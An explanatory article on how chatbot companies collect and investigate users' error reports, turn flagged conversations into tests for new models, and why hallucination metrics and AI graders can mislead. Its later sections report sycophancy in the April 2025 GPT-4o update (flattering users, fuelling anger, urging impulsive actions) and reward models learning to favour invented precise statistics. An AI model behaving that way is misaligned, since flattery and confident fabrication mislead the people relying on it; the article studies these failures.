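The thumbs-down button is the quickest way to report an error. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, a user clicks "Bad response" below an answer and can then select a reason and type a comment. Without a reason, a thumbs down could mean that the answer was false, rude or too long. Google attaches the conversation to the report, including any personal content that Gemini drew from connected apps. Some people with work or school accounts can rate an answer but can't add a comment. Google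 has a separate route for general problems, where users can include a screenshot, and another for legal complaints.

ChatGPT has a similar button, which leads to a menu of issues. OpenAI also provides a web form for reporting content that may break the law or its terms of use, so the form doesn't cover ordinary errors such as a wrong date. People who contact OpenAI support start with a virtual assistant, and a human may join if it can't resolve the problem.

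The AI search company Perplexity asks for the most useful details. Gomez, in *How can I report incorrect or inaccurate answers?*, tells its users to click a flag icon, open a support ticket or send an email. The report should include a link to the query, a description of the error and the result the user expected, so that an employee can see what happened and what the user thinks should have happened. Supplying these details takes more work than pressing a thumbs-down button, so users presumably do it less often.

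App reviews and social media posts usually reach the company without the conversation. A reviewer who writes only "wrong answer" leaves out both the question and the answer. Even a careful public complaint can omit the prompt, as Illingworth's article does. The article quotes the false claim and explains what his study really did, so staff at Anthropic could confirm the error, but they might not be able to reproduce it without the prompt.

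A reported conversation can contain a lot of personal information about the user who reported it. Trained staff at Google review feedback, and the company keeps what they review for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. Disconnecting the account would not by itself remove a name or a diagnosis that the user had typed into the chat. It also makes it hard for staff to ask the user what they meant. Anthropic keeps rated conversations, including every turn before the rated answer, for longer than ordinary ones.

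Anthropic studied users' checking habits with software that condenses conversations into broad descriptions such as "troubleshoot code". This protects privacy better than having staff read the chats, but a description that broad would leave out the wrong date or dose that a user complained about.

### Corrections typed into the chat

Many users complain to the chatbot itself. In a small experiment in *Mutable Transcripts* (2026), 94% of participants said they usually corrected mistakes by sending a follow-up message. (The percentages are consistent with a group of 17 people.) A message such as "No, that's the wrong year" stays in the chat logs for as long as the company keeps them, even if the user never presses a feedback button.

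Early work suggested that these messages were common. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, took 300 conversations from a public collection and removed those that were offensive or not in English. They found 101 pieces of feedback in the remaining 223, spread over 77 conversations. Users most often repeated or rephrased their request, doing so 37 times. They told the model it was wrong 31 times, and in 18 of those cases they also explained how to fix the error. They expressed approval only nine times.

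They then had a language model search for the same feedback. It flagged 134 passages, of which 58 really were feedback, a precision of 43%. It found 58% of the real feedback (its recall). The model never used the category for users who point out an error without correcting it, so it failed to label plain complaints such as "That's incorrect". It flagged about 174,000 examples in the whole collection. If its precision stayed at 43%, about 75,000 of them were genuine.

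A newer model with better instructions still missed most user feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 108 conversations and tested GPT-4o-mini on them. The model found only 36% of the feedback (recall), and 61% of the messages it flagged were actually feedback (precision). On short extracts that always ended in feedback, its recall was 69%. The task is much harder in a long conversation where most of the context is about something else.

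Simpler methods search for particular phrases or classify mood. *PersonaForge* (2026) searched logs for phrases such as "wrong" and "you missed", then assigned a correction to hallucination if it contained cues such as "made up", "not real" or "source?". This method is easy to run and inspect, though somebody who types "source?" may only be curious. Nam and colleagues' mood classifier found positive or negative feeling in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as had a thumb rating. Two people who labelled a sample by hand agreed with 85% of its negative labels. The classifier initially labelled pasted error messages as anger, so the researchers had to add a step that separated the developer's own words from the computer's output.

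Estimates of how common such feedback is vary widely. Sharma and colleagues cite a dataset in which about 4% of a million ChatGPT conversations contained any. *WildReward* (2026) found negative feedback in 17% of 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Liu and colleagues found feedback of some kind in 165 of 179 follow-up messages (92%) from the same collection.

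Much of the difference probably comes from definitions. Liu and colleagues counted rephrased requests and requests for missing information, while *WildReward* counted a message as neutral unless it explicitly expressed a judgment. A company could therefore report very different complaint rates from the same logs, depending on its definition. Liu and colleagues' WildChat sample was also only 34 conversations, many of them long.

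Most of this feedback is not about facts. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a model to separate complaints that would apply to anyone who asked the same question from those that reflected one person's wishes. For example, someone might ask for a pasta recipe and then say it should have been vegan, though the recipe was not wrong. The model classified only 48% of complaints as applying to everyone, and a person who checked 165 of its decisions agreed with 86% of them. The 48% would include complaints about style or missing steps, so the share of complaints about false statements must be smaller.

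The same study shows that a user's complaint can contain information the model lacks. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked models to improve faulty answers, with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, the larger model resolved 89% of complaints with the feedback and 70% without it. The smaller model resolved 53% with it and 26% without it.

They then asked an AI judge to choose the better of the two answers in cases where only the one written with feedback had fixed the problem. For the larger model's answers to real complaints, the judge chose the repaired answer only 34% of the time. A company that used such a judge to check its repairs could discard good ones.

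The results for real conversations need some caution because a model also decided whether each complaint had been resolved, and its decisions agreed only weakly with a human's (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In a parallel test with errors the researchers had planted, agreement was 0.81. The judge still chose the larger model's repaired answer only 55% of the time in that test, so its weakness does not appear only in the noisier data.

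### Complaints about correct answers

Users sometimes flag correct responses as errors. The medical students rejected 43% of correct exam answers, and Denecke and Gabarron's participants rejected 14% of accurate health advice on average. The highest rate in their study was 30%, for an answer about a child with a high fever. *WildReward* found users who objected when a model had correctly refused a sensitive request.

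Mistaken complaints can be a large share of the total even when users seldom make them, because a reasonably accurate chatbot gives many more right answers than wrong ones. Suppose the chatbot in the invented example also gives 90,000 correct answers that week. If users wrongly suspect 1% of them and report 4% of those, the company receives 36 mistaken reports alongside the 38 real ones. Nearly half of the reported answers would then be correct.

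Users sometimes report correct answers as errors, so staff have to check the disputed fact first. If they took every complaint as true, they might change answers that were already right, and a model trained on such complaints could learn to agree with users who are wrong. A mistaken report can still reveal a fault in the writing, such as a true statement so unclear that readers take it for a false one.

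### Finding the cause of a wrong dose

Suppose a chatbot gives the dose of a medicine as eight tablets a day, and a user reports that this is wrong because the leaflet allows four. The companies' public help pages do not describe how staff investigate such a report, but the possible causes suggest a sensible order in which to investigate.

An investigator would first check the current official leaflet for the user's country. The user may have an old leaflet or tablets of a different strength, in which case eight could be correct. If the answer is wrong, the investigator would then read the user's question. The chatbot may have given the correct adult dose when the user asked about a child, and more medical knowledge would not have prevented that mistake.

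If the chatbot interpreted the question correctly, the investigator needs to know whether it searched the web. If it didn't, the number came from patterns the model learned in training, and the investigator could ask the same question several times to see whether the answer changes. Answers of eight, six and three tablets would suggest guessing, while eight every time would suggest that the model had learned a wrong or outdated figure.

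If the chatbot searched, the investigator should open the pages it retrieved. If a page lists eight tablets for a patient like this one, the source is bad. If it lists four, or lists eight only for patients in hospital, the model misread it. Massenon and colleagues similarly point out that a factual complaint in an app review may reveal a failure in retrieval rather than in the model's writing.

| Cause | What the investigator finds | Likely repair |
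|---|---|---|
| Misread question | The dose is right for a different patient or product | Have the chatbot ask about age or tablet strength |
| Model's memory | No search took place | Search for doses, or abstain |
| Bad web page | The page contains the wrong dose | Exclude or demote the page |
| Misread page | The page is right and the answer differs from it | Improve how the model uses sources |

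The investigator can test the diagnosis by changing one thing at a time. If the model gives the right dose when the official leaflet replaces the original page, the page probably caused the error. If it still answers eight, the problem is in how it reads the leaflet or the question. Two causes can also combine, as when a model has learned the wrong figure and the page contains the same error.

OpenAI says its Model Quality team may review web domains that users report and apply filters so that ChatGPT relies less on unreliable ones. A filter can stop one bad page from misleading many people, but it would not correct a wrong dose that the model produced from its training or by misreporting a reliable page.

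To find out why a chatbot made an error, staff need the question, the full answer, any pages the chatbot retrieved and the model version. A report with the conversation attached provides some of this, but a one-line app review provides almost none, so staff may know that an app gave a wrong dose and have no way to find out why.

### Ranking errors by severity as well as number

A team that handled the most frequent complaints first would reach the wrong doses late. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it has 50 reports of wrong film release years and two of wrong doses. If the team assigns a harm score of 1 to each wrong year and 100 to each wrong dose, the year reports total 50 and the dose reports 200, so it handles the doses first.

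Report counts also need adjusting for how easily people notice each error. Suppose film fans notice half of the wrong years, patients notice 5% of the wrong doses, and both groups report 4% of the errors they notice. The 50 reports of wrong years then represent 2,500 false answers, and the two reports of wrong doses represent 1,000. There are 25 times as many reports of wrong years, but only 2.5 times as many actual errors.

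Low error rates can also hide serious errors. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians examined 12,999 sentences from clinical notes written by language models. Only 1.47% were hallucinated, but 44% of those could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The clinicians found them by reading every sentence, not through patient complaints.

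The harm score is the weakest part of such a ranking because somebody has to choose it, and experts disagree. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review, describes a study in which evaluators agreed only moderately on how to classify hallucinations and how much clinical risk they carried. It is often hard to tell whether an answer is dangerous or merely incomplete without knowing who will act on it. A team could have several people score each serious complaint, then look closely at the complaints whose scores differ. Two reports are too few to estimate reliably how often the chatbot gets doses wrong, but they are enough reason to test it on other medicines and count the errors.

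## Turning reported errors into tests for new models

Once a team has confirmed an error, it can put the same question to its next model and see whether the error comes back. OpenAI does this with whole conversations that ChatGPT users have flagged. The fullest account of its method is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August system card for two models called GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. (A system card is a company's report on how it tested a model and what risks it found.)

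### How the test works

OpenAI starts with ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error. It removes details that could identify the user, then has the new model write its own answer. A language model acting as a grader searches the web and marks the factual errors in that answer. OpenAI then calculates the share of claims that are false and the share of answers that contain errors.

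Suppose Illingworth had received his false summary from ChatGPT and flagged it. The new model, given the same request, might write that he and Jack published a qualitative study in 2017, that it covered poetry workshops with two community groups, one in Manchester and one in Bristol, and that the groups wrote about environmental change. If the grader divides this answer into eight claims, it should mark one as false, because the paper came out in 2018. The claim error rate is then 12.5%. The whole answer counts as faulty, just as it would if all eight claims were false.

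The new answer has the wrong year, but it no longer contains the invented finding about memory. OpenAI measures this kind of progress separately by checking whether the model repeats the specific error the user flagged. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) includes this measure alongside the answer error rate.

The grader looks for errors throughout the answer, so it can find ones that the user missed. If a user mistakenly flagged a true statement and the new model makes the same statement, a good grader will mark it as true. But the measure of repeated errors will count it as an error unless somebody checked the complaint first, and OpenAI does not say whether it does so.

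### Three sets of prompts

In the August card, OpenAI applies the same grading to three sets of prompts. The main, "factuality-heavy" set represents real ChatGPT conversations that depend a lot on facts. The user-flagged set contains the conversations described above, and the high-stakes set contains difficult medical, legal and financial prompts.

The flagged set can include only errors that somebody noticed and reported. With a high-stakes set, a company can test a model on questions about drug doses without waiting for a patient to complain. The factuality-heavy set covers more ordinary questions, including some that earlier models answered correctly, so it can show whether a new model is worse than they were at something.

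OpenAI warns that none of the three sets measures how often ChatGPT makes errors in everyday use. The company chose difficult prompts, so models should make more errors on them than in ordinary conversations. The flagged set is the clearest example, because every conversation in it contains at least one alleged error.

### Results on flagged conversations

OpenAI has published results on flagged conversations for several of its 2026 models. The table quotes OpenAI's wording where the company described a result without giving a number.

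| New model | Compared with | Result on flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant (March) | "prior models" | 22.5% fewer hallucinations with web access, 9.6% fewer without |
| GPT-5.4 (March) | GPT-5.2 | Claims 33% less likely to be false, answers 18% less likely to contain an error |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July version) | GPT-5.5 | "slightly fewer" factual errors |
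| GPT-5.6 Sol (August version) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates about 60% lower |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August version) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates about 30% lower |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | GPT-5.6 Sol | "substantially fewer" factual errors |

The two figures for GPT-5.3 Instant come from OpenAI's product announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026). Presumably, both compare the new model with older ones, first with web access for all the models and then without it, so neither figure measures the benefit of web access itself. The new model's advantage was more than twice as large with web access, which suggests that much of the improvement was in how it used the pages it found.

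The figures for GPT-5.4 also come from an OpenAI announcement, which reports claims and answers separately. The other announcement, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), gives a figure for flagged conversations that covers only claims.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for errors of any kind and for repeated errors. Astra was "significantly less likely" than GPT-5.6 Sol to repeat an error that a user had flagged. Its advantage was largest at the settings where the models answer fastest and reason least. OpenAI has kept using the test, and its October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), also has a section on cases flagged by users.

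### Why the percentages do not multiply

GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant, and the August version of Sol cut error rates by about 60% compared with GPT-5.5 Instant. If these results are combined into one figure for the whole year, Sol would seem to make about a quarter as many errors as GPT-5.3 Instant (0.627 × 0.4 ≈ 0.25).

These results can't be combined, although they should be among the easiest in the table to combine because GPT-5.5 Instant appears in both comparisons. OpenAI does not say that it used the same conversations in May and August, and users keep flagging new ones. If one model cuts errors on history questions by 40% and its successor cuts errors on sports questions by 60%, nobody can tell from those figures how much errors on history questions have fallen in total.

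The May figure is also based on claims, while the August figure is for "factual error rates", which could mean claims, answers or both. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in June, between the two figures, and it normally compares new models with the latest versions of old ones. In the August card, OpenAI warns that its disallowed-content scores generally can't be compared with those in earlier cards because its graders and datasets change. The same problem affects its hallucination tests.

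The two results for Sol suggest that the choice of older model can strongly affect a comparison. The July version made only "slightly fewer" errors than GPT-5.5, while the August version made about 60% fewer than GPT-5.5 Instant. Differences between the two versions of Sol may explain part of the gap. But GPT-5.5 reasons before it answers, and Instant models answer quickly, so the August version probably had an easier model to beat.

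A company can also report a bigger improvement by comparing a new model with a weak predecessor. The website Aigazine reports three older models' error rates from OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (December 2025). OpenAI tested the models on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, again using an AI grader with web access.

| Model | False claims | Answers with a major error |
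|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.1 Thinking was worse than GPT-5 Thinking on both measures. GPT-5.2 cut the share of faulty answers by 34% compared with GPT-5.1, but by only 21% compared with GPT-5. The first figure is larger because GPT-5.1 gave faulty answers more often than GPT-5 did.

### Why claim and answer error rates move differently

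GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, but its answers were only 18% less likely to contain an error. Simple probability can produce a gap like this. An answer is free of errors only if every claim in it is true. If each claim has a probability *p* of being false, and errors in different claims are independent of each other, an answer with *n* claims is faulty with probability

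1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each answer makes eight claims and the claim error rate is 10%, the chance that all eight claims are true is 0.9⁸, or 43%, so 57% of answers are faulty, meaning they contain at least one false claim. If a new model cuts the claim error rate by a third, to 6.7%, the share of faulty answers falls by only a quarter, to 43%, because some answers that had two or more false claims still have at least one.

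The gap between the two cuts depends on the starting error rate. The next table shows the same calculation for three starting rates, each with eight claims per answer and a 33% cut in false claims.

| Claim error rate, before and after | Faulty answers, before and after | Cut in faulty answers |
|---|---|---:|
| 1% to 0.67% | 7.7% to 5.2% | 32% |
| 10% to 6.7% | 57% to 43% | 25% |
| 20% to 13.4% | 83% to 68% | 18% |

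When errors are rare, most faulty answers contain only one, so removing it corrects the whole answer. The answer error rate then falls by nearly the same proportion as the rate of individual errors. When errors are common, the answer error rate falls by a much smaller proportion, because many faulty answers contain several errors.

The last row matches OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4. Those figures could mean that GPT-5.2 got 20% of its claims wrong on the flagged conversations, but they fit a 10% error rate in answers with sixteen claims just as well. The two percentages are consistent with a difficult set of prompts, but they aren't enough to calculate how many errors either model made.

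Errors are not independent. A model that confuses one research paper with another will probably get the authors, the year and the findings wrong in the same answer. If ten answers contain eight false claims, eight answers are faulty when each false claim is in a different answer, but only one is faulty when all eight are in the same answer, though the claim error rate is the same. If those eight all came from confusing two papers, a new model that avoids the confusion would remove them all by fixing one answer.

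Independence can't explain every gap. From GPT-5.1 Thinking to GPT-5.2 Thinking, the claim error rate fell 47%, from 1.5% to 0.8%. At such low rates, the formula predicts a similar drop in the share of faulty answers, but that share fell 34%. GPT-5.2 may have written longer answers with more claims, or its remaining errors may have been spread over more answers. The two columns may also count different things, since Aigazine says the answer figures cover major errors but doesn't put that limit on the claim figures.

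Answer length can change either measure without making a model more knowledgeable. If two of an answer's ten claims are false and a new model adds ten obvious true ones, the claim error rate falls from 20% to 10%, but the user still receives both false claims. If a model instead shortens its answers from 100 claims to 80 and a tenth are false in both cases, it makes 8 false claims instead of 10, but its claim error rate stays the same.

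OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 Instant's answers are also "tighter and more to-the-point" than before. If the 37.3% is a cut in the number of inaccurate claims rather than in their share of all claims, shorter answers could account for some of it. OpenAI adjusts its scores on the health test HealthBench for answer length, but it describes no such adjustment for hallucinations in the August card.

The answer error rate better reflects a user's experience of relying on a chatbot, because one false claim can spoil an answer. The claim error rate is better for detecting gradual progress. Neither rate accounts for severity, so a wrong publication year counts as much as a wrong dose.

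### Why the old model has to take the test again

A test built from past failures can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions by guessing and gets a random 20% of them wrong each time. Users flag all 200 errors from one attempt, and the company makes a test from those questions. A new model exactly as good as the old one would get about 40 of the 200 wrong. If the company assumed the old model fails all 200, it would report an 80% improvement when there was none.

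To avoid this, the company has to rerun the old model on the same prompts. In this example the old model would also get about 40 wrong, and the false improvement would disappear. Real models behave like this on facts they have to guess, such as a little-known person's birthday. OpenAI says the figures for older models in its recent cards come from their latest versions, which implies that it reruns them.

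A second run removes the effect of luck, but the test can still favor the new model if the two models have different weaknesses. Suppose an old model always gets 100 questions about medicine wrong, and a new model always gets 100 questions about law wrong. They make the same number of errors, but users have flagged only the old model's. On the flagged questions, the old model will score 0% and the new one 100%, however many times the company runs them.

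The measure of repeated errors is especially vulnerable to this problem. In July, Sol made "slightly fewer" errors than GPT-5.5 on flagged conversations but repeated the flagged errors "significantly less often". One explanation is that Sol avoided many of the flagged errors but made new ones in the same conversations. If many of the flagged errors were GPT-5.5's own, GPT-5.5 would have been especially likely to repeat them. OpenAI says only that the flags came from users of its "prior models", so the size of this effect is hard to judge.

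So far, new models have not improved more on the flagged set than on prompts that OpenAI chose for other reasons, as they should if the flagged set strongly favoured them. GPT-5.3 Instant cut hallucinations on high-stakes prompts by 26.8% with web access and 19.7% without, compared with 22.5% and 9.6% on flagged conversations. GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims on high-stakes prompts and 37.3% fewer on flagged ones. In August, Sol improved by about 60% on the flagged, factuality-heavy and high-stakes sets. Luna improved by about 30% on the flagged and factuality-heavy sets and by more than 60% on the high-stakes set.

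This is moderately good evidence that the gains are real and extend beyond old complaints. The flagged set could still be biased, because flagged questions may be harder to improve on than others, which could cancel out the bias. A company could test for the bias by collecting complaints about the new model after its release and running both models on both sets of complaints. If each model did better on the other's failures, the size of the difference would show how much the choice of prompts mattered.

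The flagged set also underrepresents errors that users tend to miss. As in the earlier example of obvious and hidden errors, a model could fix more than half of the reported errors and still give most of the same false answers. The grader can reduce this problem by finding hidden errors in the flagged conversations, but it can't add conversations that nobody flagged.

A test can also become unreliable if developers train the new model on the same conversations, because the model may learn the right answers to those questions and still fail on similar ones. OpenAI's training data include information from users, and the company doesn't say in the August card whether it excludes the test conversations. A careful team would use some complaints to improve the model and save the rest for testing.

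### When the grader makes mistakes

An AI grader lets a company check far more answers than people could read, but it can miss false claims or mark true ones as false. When false claims are rare, even a small rate of wrongly marked true claims can distort the results.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims and 10 of them are false. If the grader catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly marks 1% of the true ones as false, it will report about 19 errors, of which only 9 are real. If the next model makes only 5 false claims in 1,000, the grader will report about 14 errors, a drop of only 24% even though the number of false claims has halved.

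The same grader does much better on a difficult set of prompts. If 200 of the 1,000 claims are false, it reports 188 errors. If the next model halves the number of false claims to 100, the grader reports 99 errors, a fall of 47%. This is a good reason to test on flagged and high-stakes conversations, even though they can't be used to measure everyday error rates. OpenAI says it made the sets difficult partly to provide "a sensitive research signal".

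Some mistakes don't average out in this way. If a web page contains a wrong dose and both the chatbot and the grader rely on it, the grader will approve the error. A grader may also make the same factual errors as the model it is checking, particularly if the same company trained both on similar text. Other claims, such as a private person's birthday, have no reliable source online. A grader that marks unconfirmed claims as false will report many more errors than one that doesn't.

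Dividing an answer into claims also requires judgment. One grader might treat "two community groups, one in Manchester and one in Bristol" as a single claim, while another might count three. If Bristol is wrong, the first grader finds one false claim out of one, and the second finds one or two out of three, depending on whether that grader also marks the number of groups wrong. Both would mark the answer as faulty, so the answer error rate depends less on how graders count claims.

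A company can check its grader by having people judge a sample of the same claims. The August card doesn't report how often OpenAI's grader agrees with people. An agreement rate alone could mislead, though. If only 1% of claims are false, a grader that marked everything as true would agree with a perfect human checker 99% of the time and never find an error. It would be more useful to report the share of false claims that the grader misses and the share of true claims that it wrongly marks as false.

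The sample should also come from real conversations, because the model that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used to judge whether complaints had been resolved was much less reliable on them than on planted errors. A grader that checks facts could have the same weakness. The human checkers also need time and sources.

### Estimating errors in everyday use

A relative improvement doesn't tell users how often to expect an error. A 60% cut could mean the share of faulty answers fell from 50% to 20%, or from 5% to 2%. Someone who asks ten questions would get three fewer faulty answers on average in the first case, and would probably notice no difference in the second.

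The older figures for the GPT-5 models are useful because they are absolute rates, measured on prompts that resembled ordinary conversations. Only 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were false, but 5.8% of its answers, or about one in 17, contained a major error. At that rate, ten million answers in a day would include about 580,000 with a major error. GPT-5.1 Thinking made major errors in three more answers per hundred.

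Reports of the same improvement can also give different percentages. AiNews reports that, according to OpenAI, answers with errors were 30% less common from GPT-5.2 Thinking than from GPT-5.1 Thinking. The error rates in Aigazine work out to a 34% reduction. Rounding can't explain the difference, so OpenAI may have used different prompts for the two figures or counted minor errors in only one.

These rates are a year old and describe models that OpenAI has since replaced. It would be wrong to update them by applying the later improvements (for example, cutting 5.8% by 60% to get 2.3%), because the August result came from different models and from prompts OpenAI selected for difficulty.

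In the July card, OpenAI describes another way to estimate how a model will behave in everyday use. It takes a random sample of past text-only ChatGPT conversations from users who allow the company to use their data. The new model rewrites the last answer in each conversation, and another model labels the new answers. OpenAI can then forecast, before release, how often the new model will behave in a certain way. Unlike a set of flagged conversations, the sample includes conversations in which nothing went wrong.

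OpenAI has used this method mainly for content that breaks its rules and for dishonest or otherwise unwanted behaviour, rather than for all factual errors. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it forecast a 10% reduction in "concealed uncertainty" compared with GPT-5.5. Its comments imply that it also forecast a rise in fabricated facts, although it did not list this among the significant changes. OpenAI was not very concerned, because fabricated facts were rare and the model that labelled them was known to be less precise for this category. When a behaviour is rare, false alarms can make up much of the count, as in the earlier example.

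The forecasts are also rough. OpenAI tested the method on GPT-5.5, whose behaviour in real use it could already measure, and the typical forecast of unwanted behaviour was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, the forecast might be 15 or about 7. That is accurate enough to tell a rare problem from a common one, but OpenAI could miss a modest improvement. It partly avoids this by comparing two forecasts, one for each model, so that some errors cancel out.

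### A hallucination rate that changed twice in about a day

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed a score of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores appear to measure misleading claims that a model makes about its own abilities, such as saying that it can use a tool it doesn't have, rather than the share of all its answers that are false. The page describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" that tests for such claims, and reports that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to make them in one evaluation, which matches the ratio of 12.2% to 4.2%.

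The figures also changed after publication. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that archived copies of the page first gave Astra's rate as 4.2%, then as 2% later that afternoon, and as 4.2% again by the next evening. Sol's rate went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra's rate was therefore 66% lower than Sol's at first, then 79% lower, then 66% lower again.

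An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the run. That variation would matter little for a score of 50%, but it is nearly as large as a rate of 4.2%.

The size of the test determines whether a drop from 4.2% to 2% could be luck. With 100 test items, the drop would mean about two failures instead of four, which could easily happen by chance, but with 10,000 items it would mean 200 instead of 420, which would be very unlikely to be chance. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, said the system card did not include the number of test items for this benchmark. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how seriously to take the difference.

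### What other companies measure

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes three of the company's tests for honesty and hallucination. One measures whether a model rejects false premises. For example, if a user asks why Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, the model should say that he won it mainly for his work on the photoelectric effect. Mythos Preview responded honestly 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had made the test harder, so these scores can't be compared with those in its earlier system cards.

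Another test, MASK, measures whether a model will say something it believes is false when pressured. Mythos Preview scored 95.4% for honesty and Opus 4.6 scored 90.3%. A low score would suggest that a model deceives or gives in to users, rather than that it lacks knowledge. The third test covers "input hallucinations", in which Claude claims to have a tool it wasn't given or invents the contents of a missing document. This test is the closest of the three to OpenAI's benchmark for claims about a model's own abilities.

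Anthropic's 80.0% is not comparable with any of OpenAI's figures. Anthropic's score is the share of false premises that the model handled honestly, so higher is better, while OpenAI reports errors. The questions also differ, so a model could correct every false premise and still invent details about a little-known research paper.

OpenAI's launch table for Astra doesn't allow a comparison between companies either, because its columns for several Claude models and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash are empty in the row for the hallucination benchmark. OpenAI could run some of its rivals' models itself, as it did with Claude models on a health test in the same table. But running them on flagged conversations would mean sending users' chats to a competitor, which could raise privacy concerns even after OpenAI had removed identifying details. The comparison would also favour the competitors, because the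 test would include only conversations in which users had noticed an error by ChatGPT.

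## How training on user approval can reward confident guessing

A company can also train a model on people's reactions to its answers. This preference training makes the answers more accurate only if the raters can tell which ones are accurate.

### From ratings to a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT's models. Developers first train a base model on examples of ideal answers, written by people or by existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them using several "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its written rules of behaviour, and whether users like them. The developers decide how much each signal counts.

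To measure what people like, developers usually start with pairs of answers. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. People can't rate every answer a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score, and in the standard version the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

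P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where *a* and *b* are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 0.4 gives about 60%. The chatbot then trains on the reward model's scores, with no rater present.

Suppose 100 raters compare two summaries of Illingworth's poetry paper. One is accurate, and the other contains the invented finding that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Ten raters look up the paper and choose the accurate summary. The other 90 only read the summaries, and 60 of them prefer the one with the statistic because it seems more informative. The false summary wins by 60 to 40, so the reward model learns to score it about 0.4 higher. It may also learn to score precise percentages higher in general, and the chatbot could then get more reward by adding them to summaries of papers that no rater has seen.

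The formula has no term for whether an answer is true, so an error lowers the score only if enough raters notice it. People can miss errors even when asked to judge an answer, as some of Denecke and Gabarron's participants did.

There is less direct evidence about what chatbot users prefer. In the fact-check of 50 responses described earlier, two users preferred the option with the most mistakes. GPT-4 also became less well calibrated during post-training. Raters rewarding a confident tone could explain this, but so could other parts of post-training.

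Language models can replace human raters, but they also judge less reliably when they lack the relevant knowledge. In their 2026 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive accounts loses its condition, so it deletes every account. A small model then tried to repair the answers, with and without a user's complaint. The researchers took the cases where only the repair written with the complaint had worked, and had a larger model choose between the two repairs. The larger model chose correctly 88% of the time when it could fix the error without help, but only 72% when it also needed the complaint to fix it. A model used as a rater may therefore be least reliable on errors that models need help to correct.

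### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known failure in training on user approval was an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had a sensible reason, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

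Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A small shift in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.4 points. At 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. (These numbers are invented, because OpenAI did not publish its weights.)

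Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its changed tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the release process included no test for it.

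OpenAI released the update despite the testers' misgivings because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test had measured thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model. OpenAI had used the new signal to train the model to win much the same approval, so the test was unlikely to reveal whether the model had become too eager to please.

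OpenAI began releasing the new model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see it was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

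OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This might help with flattery if people tire of it. It would do less about a wrong date, because someone who never discovers the error can stay satisfied for years.

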